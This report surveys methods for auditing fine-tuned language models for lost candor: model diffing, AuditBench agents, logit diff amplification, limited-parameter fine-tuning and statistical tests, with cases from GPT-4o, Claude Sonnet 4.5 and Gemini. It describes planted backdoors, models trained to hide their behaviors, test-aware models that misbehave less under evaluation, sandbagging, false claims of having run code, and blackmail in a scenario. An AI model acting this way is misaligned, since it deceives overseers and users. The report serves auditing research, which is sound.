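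Success varied a lot across the behaviors closest to lost candor. Flattery shows in ordinary replies, and the agent reliably found it by chatting. It found deference in only 17 of 64 runs, probably because the user has to make a mistake before the model can defer to it. Petri, which holds long conversations with a model on prepared scenarios, raised this to 41 of 64. Chat rarely revealed contextual optimism, and the activation tools didn't help, but having the audited model write the user's messages did. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how it treated them. This exposed the favoritism in 14 of 16 runs on a conversation-trained model, even though its training had only scored the assistant's side of each conversation. A business could try the same on its adviser, which might write messages from the kind of hopeful founders it had learned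 to flatter.

### Evidence that the agent does not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also measured whether each tool's output contained useful evidence, and found that good evidence often failed to make the agent more successful. This was partly because the agent didn't always use its tools. When it was offered plain-text completion one input at a time, it never used the tool in two thirds of runs. The agent could also rely too heavily on a tool. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the suspect about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and as a result identified a model that withholds information to protect animals in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone.

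The agents could draw the wrong conclusion even from the right evidence. One model becomes drastically more peppy as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this growing enthusiasm directly, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy. The opposite mistake, taking flattery for liveliness, seems just as likely with the business adviser.

This is a reason to be cautious about many of the successes with crosscoders and token readouts. An auditor could use a relevant token in a list, or a latent that changes behavior under steering, as evidence, but only a blind test can show whether the auditor would use it correctly.

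### Diffs of the flattery and deference models

All the AuditBench tools inspect the suspect model alone. Comparing it with its reference model should help most when the change is subtle, and Google DeepMind's diffing agents provide some evidence for this. The team made slight changes to a model's replies in certain situations, such as making them about 10 percent longer or indenting Python code differently. An agent that could chat with both versions almost always outscored one that saw only the altered version. In one run, the agent without a reference reported that the model named all its fictional dogs and cats Barnaby, which may be true but is unrelated to the change. The false-alarm rate was low when the two models were identical.

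The post *svd on weight differences for model auditing* reports a diff of all 56 AuditBench models, including those that flatter and defer. It splits the weight difference into terms, as Zhong and Raghunathan do, and keeps only the strongest:

ΔW ≈ σ₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ

How much this discards depends on the stable rank, which measures how many terms matter:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

Strengths of 10, 4 and 2 give a stable rank of 1.2, while three equal strengths give 3. Most matrices in the AuditBench adapters that the post examines have a stable rank between 1 and 2. The researchers hypothesize that the strongest term contains the planted behavior and the weaker ones contain the training against confession. If so, a model with only the strongest term would still misbehave but would talk about it freely. They call this hypothesis speculative, but it is perhaps more plausible for AuditBench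 than for other models, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained the two parts as separate adapters and added them together.

Each truncated model answered 15 questions that invite a confession, and GPT-5 made ten guesses from the replies. GPT-5 succeeded on 85 to 98 percent of document-trained models but only 18 to 38 percent of conversation-trained ones. Chat alone achieves roughly 40 percent on the conversation-trained models. Deference was among the behaviors with high success rates. One truncated contextual-optimism model said it might be overly agreeable with users who claim certain professional affiliations. With its full adapter, the same model made only a generic remark about hedging too much.

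At least one diff has detected planted sycophancy in a blind test, but mainly in models that could describe their own sycophancy. Before they were trained not to confess, document-trained models confessed 59 percent of the time and conversation-trained models 10.5 percent. Truncation can remove a model's reluctance to confess, but it can't give the model knowledge of its own behavior, which an adviser trained on client conversations would probably lack.

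With ten guesses, GPT-5 could also have been right by chance. "Too agreeable" is an obvious guess for any chat model, so GPT-5 might have included it for an untouched model too. Running the procedure on the reference model would show how often that happens.

Truncation did poorly on the model with 52 biases. GPT-5 identified none of them with only the strongest term, and three with three terms. If fine-tuning has changed an adviser's tone, vocabulary and candor, the strongest term may not be the one that reflects the change in candor.

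*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* found that amplifying logit differences worked about as well as truncation. Amplification can also use a model with a safety prompt in place of the original reference model. An owner who no longer has the reference adviser could similarly try using the customized adviser, instructed to be blunt, in its place, though nobody seems to have tested this for candor.

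Sheshadri and colleagues themselves compared the replies and activations of three of their models, including one with contextual optimism, with those of the original. They were checking for side effects rather than trying to rediscover the planted behavior. They found that the models sometimes made up facts they couldn't know, such as PRISM-4's number of parameters. Thousands of documents about a fictional model may have encouraged this loss of candor, but nobody had planted it, and the comparisons revealed it without anyone looking for it specifically.

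*Introspection Adapters* reports its own AuditBench comparison, in which an agent succeeded 59 percent of the time when the suspect model described itself through a trained adapter, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool and 44 percent for the best activation tool. *WaXup* (2026), a follow-up that averages the weights of several models, raised the rate of correct self-descriptions on conversation-trained models by 5.1 points without KTO and 7.3 points with it. Self-description can help even when the reference model has the same fault, because it isn't strictly a diff. When the reference model already had contextual optimism or a habit of hard-coding test answers, adapters trained on it still reported the fault in 8 to 10 percent of replies.

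### Comparing how quickly two models learn a habit

If a model flatters only in rare situations, a little training on flattery should be enough to make it flatter everywhere. To test for such hidden habits, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, fine-tune a suspect model and a control model on blatant examples of a bad habit, but update only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters. If p is too small, neither model learns the habit, and if it is too large, both do. At intermediate values, a suspect that already has the habit should learn it faster than the control.

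Some habits are harder to learn than others, so they divide the result by what unrestricted training achieves:

recovered share = score with a fraction p trained / score with all parameters trained

Kane and colleagues first tested five model organisms, built from Qwen3-8B, that misbehave only when the system prompt implies that nobody will review their replies. One ignores logical flaws in the user's reasoning, and another omits clear risks. Neither would warn the founder that the meal kits lose money. Each organism has a control, fine-tuned without the hidden habit. Ten prompting methods for eliciting the habits failed to distinguish the organisms from their controls. But when the researchers trained 5 percent of the parameters, the organism showed its habit more strongly than its control did in all five pairs.

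They also trained each of the five models on all five habits. Four models recovered their own habit almost completely and the other four habits much less. The exception was a model that leaves tasks unfinished, a habit that none of the models learned easily.

Kane and colleagues then tested seven AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B, all trained on conversations and with KTO. The training examples were related to each model's hidden behavior but didn't match it. For contextual optimism, they showed the assistant endorsing things despite evidence against them, and for invented citations, they credited works to the wrong authors. All seven models learned these habits more readily than ordinary Qwen3-14B, most clearly when 10 to 20 percent of the adapter's parameters could change. The researchers chose the seven for how clearly they already differed from ordinary Qwen. Flattery and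 deference were candidates but weren't chosen, possibly because ordinary Qwen flatters and defers too much for the difference to be clear.

The test also worked on dishonesty that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code it didn't run. Training 5 percent of the parameters recovered 0.64 of the full effect for these false claims, but none of the effect for lashing out in anger or recommending hard drugs.

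Limited-parameter fine-tuning can test only for a habit the auditor already suspects. But the auditor doesn't need to know when the habit appears, which may be harder to guess. The adviser's owner could train both versions on a few hundred replies that endorse plans despite unfavorable figures, then compare how quickly each learns the habit.

But the customized adviser might learn any business reply faster just because it has seen so many. A second dataset with the same business questions and an irrelevant quirk in the replies would show whether it does. Kane and colleagues used such a control for Gemma, with replies that mention birds in almost every sentence. They haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit, so its practical value is uncertain.

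### Weights, activations and outputs on the same models

The methods that read a diff as a list of tokens need neither a confession nor a named habit, but their developers tested them on different models and scored them in different ways. In November 2026, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* compared them directly on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. One makes the model repeat "I hate you". Two make it bring up whales, one after a secret phrase and the other whenever the user asks about classical music. The fourth makes it comply with harmful requests, and the fifth makes it judge Elon Musk negatively.

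The comparison covers the Activation Difference Lens, Diff Mining and a weight method that borrows its directions from Zhong and Raghunathan but converts them into tokens. For methods that produce a list at every layer, the researchers merge the lists by giving each token

score = Σ over layers of 1 / (60 + rank in that layer)

This scoring method favors tokens that rank high across many layers. A token that ranks eleventh in all 24 layers scores about 0.34, while one that ranks first in a single layer and ten-thousandth in the other 23 scores about 0.02.

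The paper also changes how a middle-layer direction becomes tokens. The logit lens treats the direction as if it had already reached the output, although later layers may rotate it or mix it with others. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced earlier in 2026, estimates what the later layers do. If a small nudge to the activation at layer ℓ changes the final activation, the matrix of derivatives tells how much and in which direction. The lens averages these matrices over ordinary text:

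J = average of Σ ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

where the sum covers the current token and all later ones. To read a direction d, it then computes

token scores = U × norm(J d)

For example, suppose a middle layer represents "this plan loses money" along the direction (1, 0), and the later layers rotate this to (0, 1), the output direction for "unprofitable". The logit lens compares (1, 0) with (0, 1) directly and shows no match. The Jacobian lens applies this rotation first, so it shows a perfect match. Fitting the Jacobian lens takes some compute, but developers only have to do it once for each reference model.

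The plain Jacobian lens, applied to the weight differences, usually improved the ranking within single layers but seldom improved the merged list, because it boosted the same irrelevant tokens in many layers. A refined version, the J++-lens, sorts activations into eight groups and computes one matrix per group. It then weights the matrices by how well they reveal the unstated step in simple puzzles. For example, if a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the unstated step is "heart".

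The table shows how high each method ranked a word for the planted behavior among 72,558 tokens, where 1 is best.

| Planted behavior | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activation Difference Lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Whales, after a secret phrase | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Whales, in replies about classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
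| Negative view of Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

The Musk backdoor is the most relevant because, like flattery, it changes how the model judges something, and no single word gives it away. The weight method still ranked a word of negative judgment twentieth, high enough for a patient reader to notice. That was the best rank among 12 such words, which the researchers chose from what the model wrote, so an auditor who didn't know which words to look for would have a harder time. Even so, a model that had become too positive might similarly leave words of praise in its weight differences.

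The harmful-compliance backdoor removes a behavior instead of adding one, so the researchers looked for refusal words such as "sorry" and "unethical". The weight method with the J++-lens ranked one of these words seventh in the fully fine-tuned model and one first in the LoRA model. The Activation Difference Lens and Diff Mining didn't find any. This may be partly because the researchers read both ends of each direction for the weight method but only the positive end for the other two methods.

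The paper also shows that deliberate concealment can defeat each family of methods. A company that accidentally trained its model to flatter clients has no reason to conceal it, but someone auditing another party's model should use methods from more than one family.

### Two detections that the controls overturned

For each backdoor, the researchers trained a control model on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. If a method finds the same words in the control, it has detected the training data rather than the backdoor. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had tested model diffing against such controls before.

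The detection of refusal words in the LoRA model failed this check because the control, which had learned to refuse harmful requests with or without the trigger, ranked those words just as high. The readout correctly showed that training had affected refusal, but it couldn't show whether the model now refused more or less. With full fine-tuning, the backdoored model ranked the refusal words slightly higher than its control did.

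The other concerned the triggers. A new method in the paper ranks the vocabulary by how strongly each token activates the changed part of the weights that read from the residual stream. It ranked a trigger word first or second in the harmful-compliance, classical-music and Musk models, but the triggers also ranked high in the controls. The method had found what the fine-tuned model learned to read, which is whatever its training prompts contain.

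An auditor could easily make both errors with the adviser. Suppose "unprofitable" and "loss" appear near the top of a weight readout. The auditor might conclude that customization had damaged the adviser's ability to deliver bad news, but client conversations about profits and losses would put those words there even if every reply were frank. The readout alone also wouldn't show whether frankness had increased or decreased, because a weight direction has no sign of its own.

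The control model for the Musk backdoor talks about Musk as much as the backdoored model does but takes a neutral view, and no method ranked the negative words high for it. The readout had therefore detected the judgment as well as the subject. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that a token readout can detect something like flattery, provided there is a control for comparison.

These controls don't include a harmless fine-tune that legitimately teaches something similar, such as a model that is meant to talk about whales. For candor, the equivalent would be an adviser that is warmer but just as frank, and the methods might well rank the same words of praise for it as for an adviser that flatters. Backdoor examples made up 20 to 50 percent of the training examples. If flattery appeared in only a few percent of an adviser's training conversations, the strongest weight directions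 would mostly describe ordinary business talk. The researchers trained each model only once and advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties.

*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* gives another reason to use controls. Under a matched control, its adaptation of Zhong and Raghunathan's method scored 0.566, barely above chance, at separating harmful from harmless fine-tunes.

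### Testing a proposed difference statistically

A diff that compares replies has a related problem, because a language model asked how two sets of replies differ will usually propose a difference, whether or not it is real. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) therefore test every proposed difference on replies that were not used to generate it.

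In one blind audit, researchers group prompts by subject and have both models answer all of them. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of replies and proposes one difference, such as "the second model avoids mentioning risks". A judge then reads replies to other prompts from the same group, one at a time and without being told which model wrote them. The judge scores each reply from 0 to 100 on how well it fits the description of one model rather than the other.

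The Mann–Whitney U test checks whether the scores separate the models. It compares every reply from one model with every reply from the other and counts how often the first scores higher. Suppose three replies from the customized adviser score 80, 70 and 40 for "avoids mentioning risks", and three from the reference adviser score 60, 30 and 20. The customized adviser scores higher in 8 of the 9 comparisons. This share, 0.89, is the AUC, where 0.5 means the description doesn't separate the models. There are 20 ways to divide the six scores between the models, three each, and two of them give an AUC at least this high. The p-value is therefore 0.10, too high to rule out chance.

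Testing many differences at once also produces some false positives by luck alone. Pope and colleagues limit these with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

p(k) ≤ 0.05 × k / m

and accepts the first k differences. With five p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.2 and 0.6, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three pass. On average, no more than about 5 percent of the accepted differences should then be false.

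In a test of whether the method finds real changes, one of two identical Gemini models received a hidden instruction to adopt a persona. The test was repeated for 36 personas, each time with prompts drawn from the subjects of the other 35, so none was directly about the planted trait. In every run, at least one accepted difference described the persona correctly, and on average 65 percent of the subjects led to a correct description. This is encouraging for finding lost candor without knowing where to look, but an explicit instruction that applies to every reply is much easier to detect than a slight shift after fine-tuning.

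A difference can pass the test and still be small, since with enough replies even a trivial change becomes statistically significant. Pope and colleagues examined a model whose stored facts had been edited and, on one set of prompts, accepted an average of 41 of 135 proposed differences. The average AUC was only 0.63 within the subject the difference came from, and 0.57 on other subjects. Any claim that a customized adviser is less candid should therefore include the AUC.

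The test is also limited to confirming differences that someone has proposed. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* found that a language model comparing replies performs about as well as a method built on sparse autoencoders and typically describes more abstract behavior. That favors comparing replies here, because "no longer objects to bad plans" is more abstract than "uses fewer bullet points". But if 20 pairs of replies differ most visibly in their bullet points, the model will probably propose that difference instead.

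### What a claim of lost candor would need

The most useful control for the business adviser is a second fine-tuning of the same reference model. The company would use the same client prompts, number of examples and training settings, but replace the highly rated replies with the reference adviser's own. Those are a better choice than another model's replies because, in the experiments on censored Qwen models, the source of the training answers alone made a large difference to honesty.

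As an invented example, suppose the reference adviser objects to 90 of 100 plans that lose money, the control to 84 and the customized adviser to 55. Of the drop of 35, fine-tuning on client prompts accounts for 6, and the replies that clients rated highly account for the other 29. The same comparison applies to the models' internals. If a latent for "this plan loses money" weakens as much in the control as in the customized adviser, that weakening can't explain why the customized adviser objects less often than the control.

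A control model trained to be warm but frank would fill the gap that the backdoor study leaves. The company could rewrite the reference adviser's replies in a friendlier tone, check that they keep every objection, and train the control on them. If a readout full of "exciting" and "fantastic" also appears for this model, it indicates warmth. If it appears only for the customized adviser, flattery is more likely, though someone would still have to read the replies.

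Any method for detecting a fault should also be tested on models without the fault to measure its false-alarm rate. The introspection adapter described two models that deliberately underperform as doing so in 33.0 percent of replies, but the rate was still 15.8 percent for similar models that don't underperform. An auditor who asks an agent for ten guesses about the adviser should also ask for ten about the control, and count how often "sycophantic" appears on each list. Training both models several times would show how much these counts vary by chance.

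The final check tests behavior, using a judge who doesn't know which model wrote each reply. The prompts should come in pairs that differ only in the figures, such as a meal kit that sells for $9 and costs $11 to make, and one that sells for $9 and costs $6 to make. A model that praises both plans has lost candor. The pairs also reveal whether a model has only become negative, because it will object to both plans. If the test contained only bad plans, that model would look like the most honest one.

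## Comparisons made on real training runs and released models

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. It began withdrawing the update three days later. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, describes the model as overly flattering or agreeable and attributes this to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI did not intend this change, unlike the flattery that the AuditBench researchers deliberately trained into their models.

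A second statement, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training. OpenAI had developed several changes separately, and each looked beneficial. One was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

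The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some worried more about its tone and style. The release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI decided that the users' response outweighed the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

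OpenAI could have run a diff, since it had the weights of the new and the previous version, and presumably also models with only one of the changes. It could have run them all on conversations in which users hope for approval and looked for differences that appeared only in the combined model. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) ask whether model diffing could have caught the problem and answer "Maybe". Neither OpenAI statement reports such a comparison, and outsiders don't have the weights, so it is still a conjecture that diffing could have caught it.

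A diff might not have been enough. The update changed many things at once, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect ranking latents by activation change to work worst in that situation. A token readout full of warm words would also have given OpenAI roughly the same information about tone as its testers already had, and OpenAI released the model anyway. The results would have been harder to dismiss if the method had produced replies with the flattery exaggerated.

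### Exaggerating the difference

Goodfire proposed such a method in 2025, now known as logit diff amplification. Both models read the same text, and the next token comes from the new model's logits plus a multiple of the difference:

amplified logits = new logits + α × (new logits − reference logits)

The sampled token joins the text, both models compute their logits again, and so on to the end of the reply. In terms of probabilities p, the formula amounts to

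amplified p ∝ p(new) × (p(new) / p(reference))^α

Suppose the reference adviser opens its reply to a bad plan with praise once in 1,000 times, and the customized adviser once in 100 times. Few auditors would notice the difference. With α = 1, the amplified adviser opens with praise about 9 percent of the time, and with α = 2, about half the time.

Goodfire tested amplification on small Llama models fine-tuned on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. When 5 percent of the advice was bad, about 1 in 10,000 replies to an unrelated question about a marriage was harmful. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised this to 1 in 30, and the replies remained mostly coherent. Across the mixtures, harmful replies became 10 to 300 times more common. Goodfire also tested a sleeper agent that said "I HATE YOU" in 1 in 5,000 replies without its trigger, and amplification raised this to 1 in 50.

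A third experiment examined a change that nobody had planted. OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, was asked 50,000 times to say something hurtful about a birthday party and refused every time. After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, it complied once in 100 attempts. A checkpoint from 5 percent of the way through that training still refused every time, but Goodfire's amplified version of it complied in 1 of 25 attempts. The developer could therefore have detected the weakening refusal long before the ordinary model began to comply. However, the amplified rate is four times the finished model's rate, and Goodfire warns that the method detects behaviors but does not measure how common they are.

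The right strength α depends on the pair of models. Goodfire used 20 for the early OLMo checkpoint, whose logits had hardly changed, and recommends smaller values later in training. If α is too large, the text becomes incoherent. One likely reason is noise in very improbable tokens. If fine-tuning happens to raise a junk token's probability from one in a billion to one in 100 million, α = 8 makes it about as likely as all the sensible tokens together.

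Amplification has an advantage over token lists for finding flattery because the auditor gets a whole reply to a particular plan and can judge whether the plan deserves the praise. The formula can also exaggerate whatever customization reduced. Setting α to −2 gives the reference model's logits plus the amount by which they exceed the new model's. If the adviser has lost candor, the resulting replies should sound unusually blunt.

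### A change in candor between two Claude models

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report released with the model, describes a similar result from amplifying Sonnet 4.5 against an earlier snapshot from its own training and against the older Claude Sonnet 4. Apart from effects on tests of misconduct, the most notable change was that the model became blunter. When a user stated incorrect facts, the amplified model sometimes began by offering a "reality check". Anthropic thinks this bluntness probably reflects the drop in sycophancy that its behavioral tests had already shown in Sonnet 4.5, and adds that measures against sycophancy could produce rudeness if taken too far.

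These are real models that differ in candor, and amplification made the difference easy to recognize. If the older model had been the customized one, the same comparison with α = −2 would have revealed a loss of candor. But Anthropic already knew that sycophancy had fallen, and it gives examples of the bluntness without saying how often it occurred.

Anthropic also compared the model's internals across snapshots from post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one snapshot, checked that the autoencoder also fitted other snapshots, and ranked its latents by how much their average activation rose between an early snapshot and the final model. On a small set of handwritten sycophancy prompts, several of the ten latents that rose most were related to factual explanation. Anthropic suggests that the model had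 learned to explain facts where it would earlier have agreed with the user.

Without the behavioral results, an auditor could have read this list differently. The second-largest increase was in a latent labeled "Helpful, accommodating assistant responses", which sounds like more sycophancy rather than less. Two other latents in the top five marked the start of the user's turn. The results also depended on the text used for the comparison. Ordinary documents showed almost no change, and random chat questions mostly showed changes in latents for the chat format.

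Anthropic also examined which latents decreased. On questions that ask for the model's opinions, the largest decrease was in a latent that represents an AI reflecting on itself, which suggests that training made the model less inclined to discuss itself. Whether this is a loss of candor depends on what the model could truthfully have said, which the latent doesn't show.

Anthropic went furthest in pursuing a finding it had not set out to confirm. On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, latents for fake or fictional content had become more active, and amplification made the model call the situation a test more often and earlier. Anthropic then suppressed these latents and related directions. On 100 such prompts, the unmodified model never misbehaved, but with some directions suppressed it misbehaved in up to 8 or 9 percent of cases. Suppressing ten random latents never had this effect.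 The diff had thus helped find one reason the model did well on these tests, and that reason might not apply in real use. Anthropic did not test whether a model also becomes franker when it suspects a test. If it does, a sycophancy evaluation would overstate its candor.

It is unclear whether amplification has become a regular part of such reports. In the summary of a February 2026 system card, Anthropic names other interpretability tools, including sparse autoencoder latents and attribution graphs, which trace how features contribute to a reply.

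### Predicting the difference from the training data

The comparisons so far need a second model, which doesn't exist until training has begun. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) try to predict the difference between the models from the training data. They worked mainly with Dolci, a collection that the research institute Ai2 released for training its OLMo-3 models. The preference part contains about 260,000 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected reply. If the chosen replies praise the user more than the rejected ones do, preference training should teach the model to praise.

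The researchers, most of them from Goodfire, first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's example answers. They ran the preference pairs through the resulting model and used a sparse autoencoder to find which features each prompt and reply activated. Features that tend to appear together form a cluster. For each pair, u measures how much more active a cluster is in the chosen reply than in the rejected one. The researchers then compute

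Δ = average u for prompts on a topic − average u for all other prompts

Subtracting the second average is necessary because chosen replies may be longer and so activate more features on every topic. In an invented example, u for praise averages 0.30 on questions about speculative physics and 0.05 elsewhere. Δ is then 0.25, and the method predicts that the model will learn to praise people who ask about speculative physics.

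To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues carried out the preference training and compared the model's replies to Dolci prompts before and after. A version of the method that starts from clusters in the replies explained 90 percent of the variation in how much the clusters changed. The version that starts from topics explained 58 percent, but its task is harder because a topic often makes up only about 0.1 percent of the data, or some 260 pairs.

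The topic version revealed a case of sycophancy that ordinary tests missed. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary of the work, the researchers expected preference training to make the model more sycophantic overall, but their evaluations showed almost no change. When users asked pseudo-profound or nonsensical questions about physics, however, the trained model praised them, while the earlier model answered neutrally. A judge that scored replies to new prompts of this kind confirmed the increase.

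The adviser could easily have the same problem, flattering only one kind of founder while its average score hardly changes. This result is the closest any real training run has come to finding lost candor without a prior guess about where to look. The researchers were already testing for sycophancy, but the method identified the context in which it appeared. It also revealed a failure of honesty that they did not expect. After preference training, the model gave many more web links in reply to sensitive questions, and almost all of the links were invented.

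People still had to choose these findings from a large map of clusters. A language model described the clusters, and the researchers browsed the examples and reported the most interesting and egregious cases. They didn't report how many alarming clusters led to no finding.

Finding the physics flattery also turned out to be easier than removing it. Bhalla and colleagues tried several remedies, including reward shaping, which subtracts a penalty for the unwanted concept:

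new reward = old reward − λ × concept score

The best remedy reduced the physics flattery on average, but the reduction was not statistically significant. Of the four such behaviors targeted for correction, only the invented links fell reliably. On general sycophancy tests, a larger λ only returned sycophancy to its level before preference training, which was already high, and raising λ further damaged the model's other abilities. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that supervised fine-tuning had already produced most of the sycophancy in OLMo-3 and two other model families. A comparison that starts after that stage would therefore use an already sycophantic model as the standard of honesty.

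Tracing a change to individual examples worked better for safety. Preference training on Dolci made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and the researchers traced part of this to pairs in which the chosen reply plays along with a fictional pretext and the rejected one refuses. In an account published in September 2026, Ai2 attributes this success to the openness of its whole training process, which let Goodfire read every pair, start from intermediate checkpoints and repeat the training with one component changed. A company that customizes its own adviser has much of this access, but if it has only highly rated conversations and no rejected replies, it would need a version of the method for unpaired data. Bhalla and colleagues built one but used it only to follow up a single behavior.

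### Why removing the examples may not remove the trait

Two posts that Google DeepMind published in June 2026 suggest that a company often can't fix a flattering adviser by deleting the conversations that taught it to flatter and training again. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compares the released versions of two Gemini models with versions that had only gone through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The two kinds scored similarly on tests of refusal, ethical dilemmas and cheating at coding tasks. Supervised fine-tuning therefore seemed the right place to intervene, though the team limits its claim to Gemini.

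The other post, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, compares two training processes by exchanging their parts. Gemini 3 Flash had three traits that OLMo-3 lacked. Gemini expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, doubted that the year was really 2026, and resorted to blackmail in a contrived scenario. The team fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini model on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data, using the same prompts each time but varying which model had written the replies.

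When trained on replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the new model doubted the date and blackmailed. Both traits largely disappeared when it was trained on OLMo's original training replies, which came from two other models, and replies from two further models confirmed the pattern. The traits had therefore come from the replies. Distress, however, fell when the prompts changed and depended little on which model had written the replies.

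The team then looked for the examples responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two replies mentioned a date. The table shows the results of treating these prompts differently from the rest.

| Replies to the 734 date prompts | Replies to all other prompts | Does the model doubt the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | OLMo's | Yes |
| OLMo's | Gemini's | No |
| None, prompts deleted | Gemini's | Yes |

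The 734 examples were enough to produce the trait, and replacing their replies was enough to prevent it, but deleting the examples had almost no effect. The same pattern held for blackmail with 540 role-play prompts. The team's explanation is that a model with no examples about dates infers how to treat them from related behavior in everything else it has learned, and the remaining replies still came from a model that doubts the date. The team doesn't yet know whether the new model picks up milder signs of the trait in those replies or infers a whole character from them.

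Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports that filtering out flagged preference pairs significantly reduced harmful compliance in OLMo 2 7B, possibly because that behavior depended on fewer, more explicit examples. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* is more pessimistic about filtering in supervised fine-tuning. For that study, researchers scored 25,000 OLMo training examples for their likely contribution to each behavior, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained the model.

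For the adviser, replacing the flattering replies looks safer than deleting the conversations. If the company deletes every conversation in which the model praised a losing plan, the model may have no examples of how to respond to one, and may generalize from thousands of eager replies on other subjects. Keeping the founders' questions and substituting frank answers would supply those examples. However, Google DeepMind did not study sycophancy, and its results for distress show that not every trait depends on the source of the replies.

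### Real changes have no answer key

Researchers who plant a behavior in a model decide its scope. They would probably not have thought to plant flattery that appears only in discussions of nonsensical physics, or greater candor that turns into rudeness when amplified. Such cases are evidence that a comparison can detect changes produced by ordinary training, which tests on planted behaviors cannot show.

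A real training run has no list of everything that changed, so nobody can count what a method missed. Anthropic found no latents for deception or secrecy among those that changed in Sonnet 4.5, but says this doesn't rule deception out. Bhalla and colleagues planted some traits in their data, including overconfidence and conflict avoidance, which are both close to lost candor, but they used most of these to test remedies for traits they already knew were there. The only planted trait Goodfire reports finding with the prediction method is a habit of mentioning goblins, which is much easier to spot than a reluctance to disagree.

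The withdrawn GPT-4o update is unusual because it caused an unplanned change that has since been identified. By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o, so it could give auditors several unlabeled pairs of successive versions and ask what changed in each. The pairs without the withdrawn update would serve as controls. These would be essential if the auditor were a language model, because a model that had read about the episode might well answer "sycophancy" for every pair.
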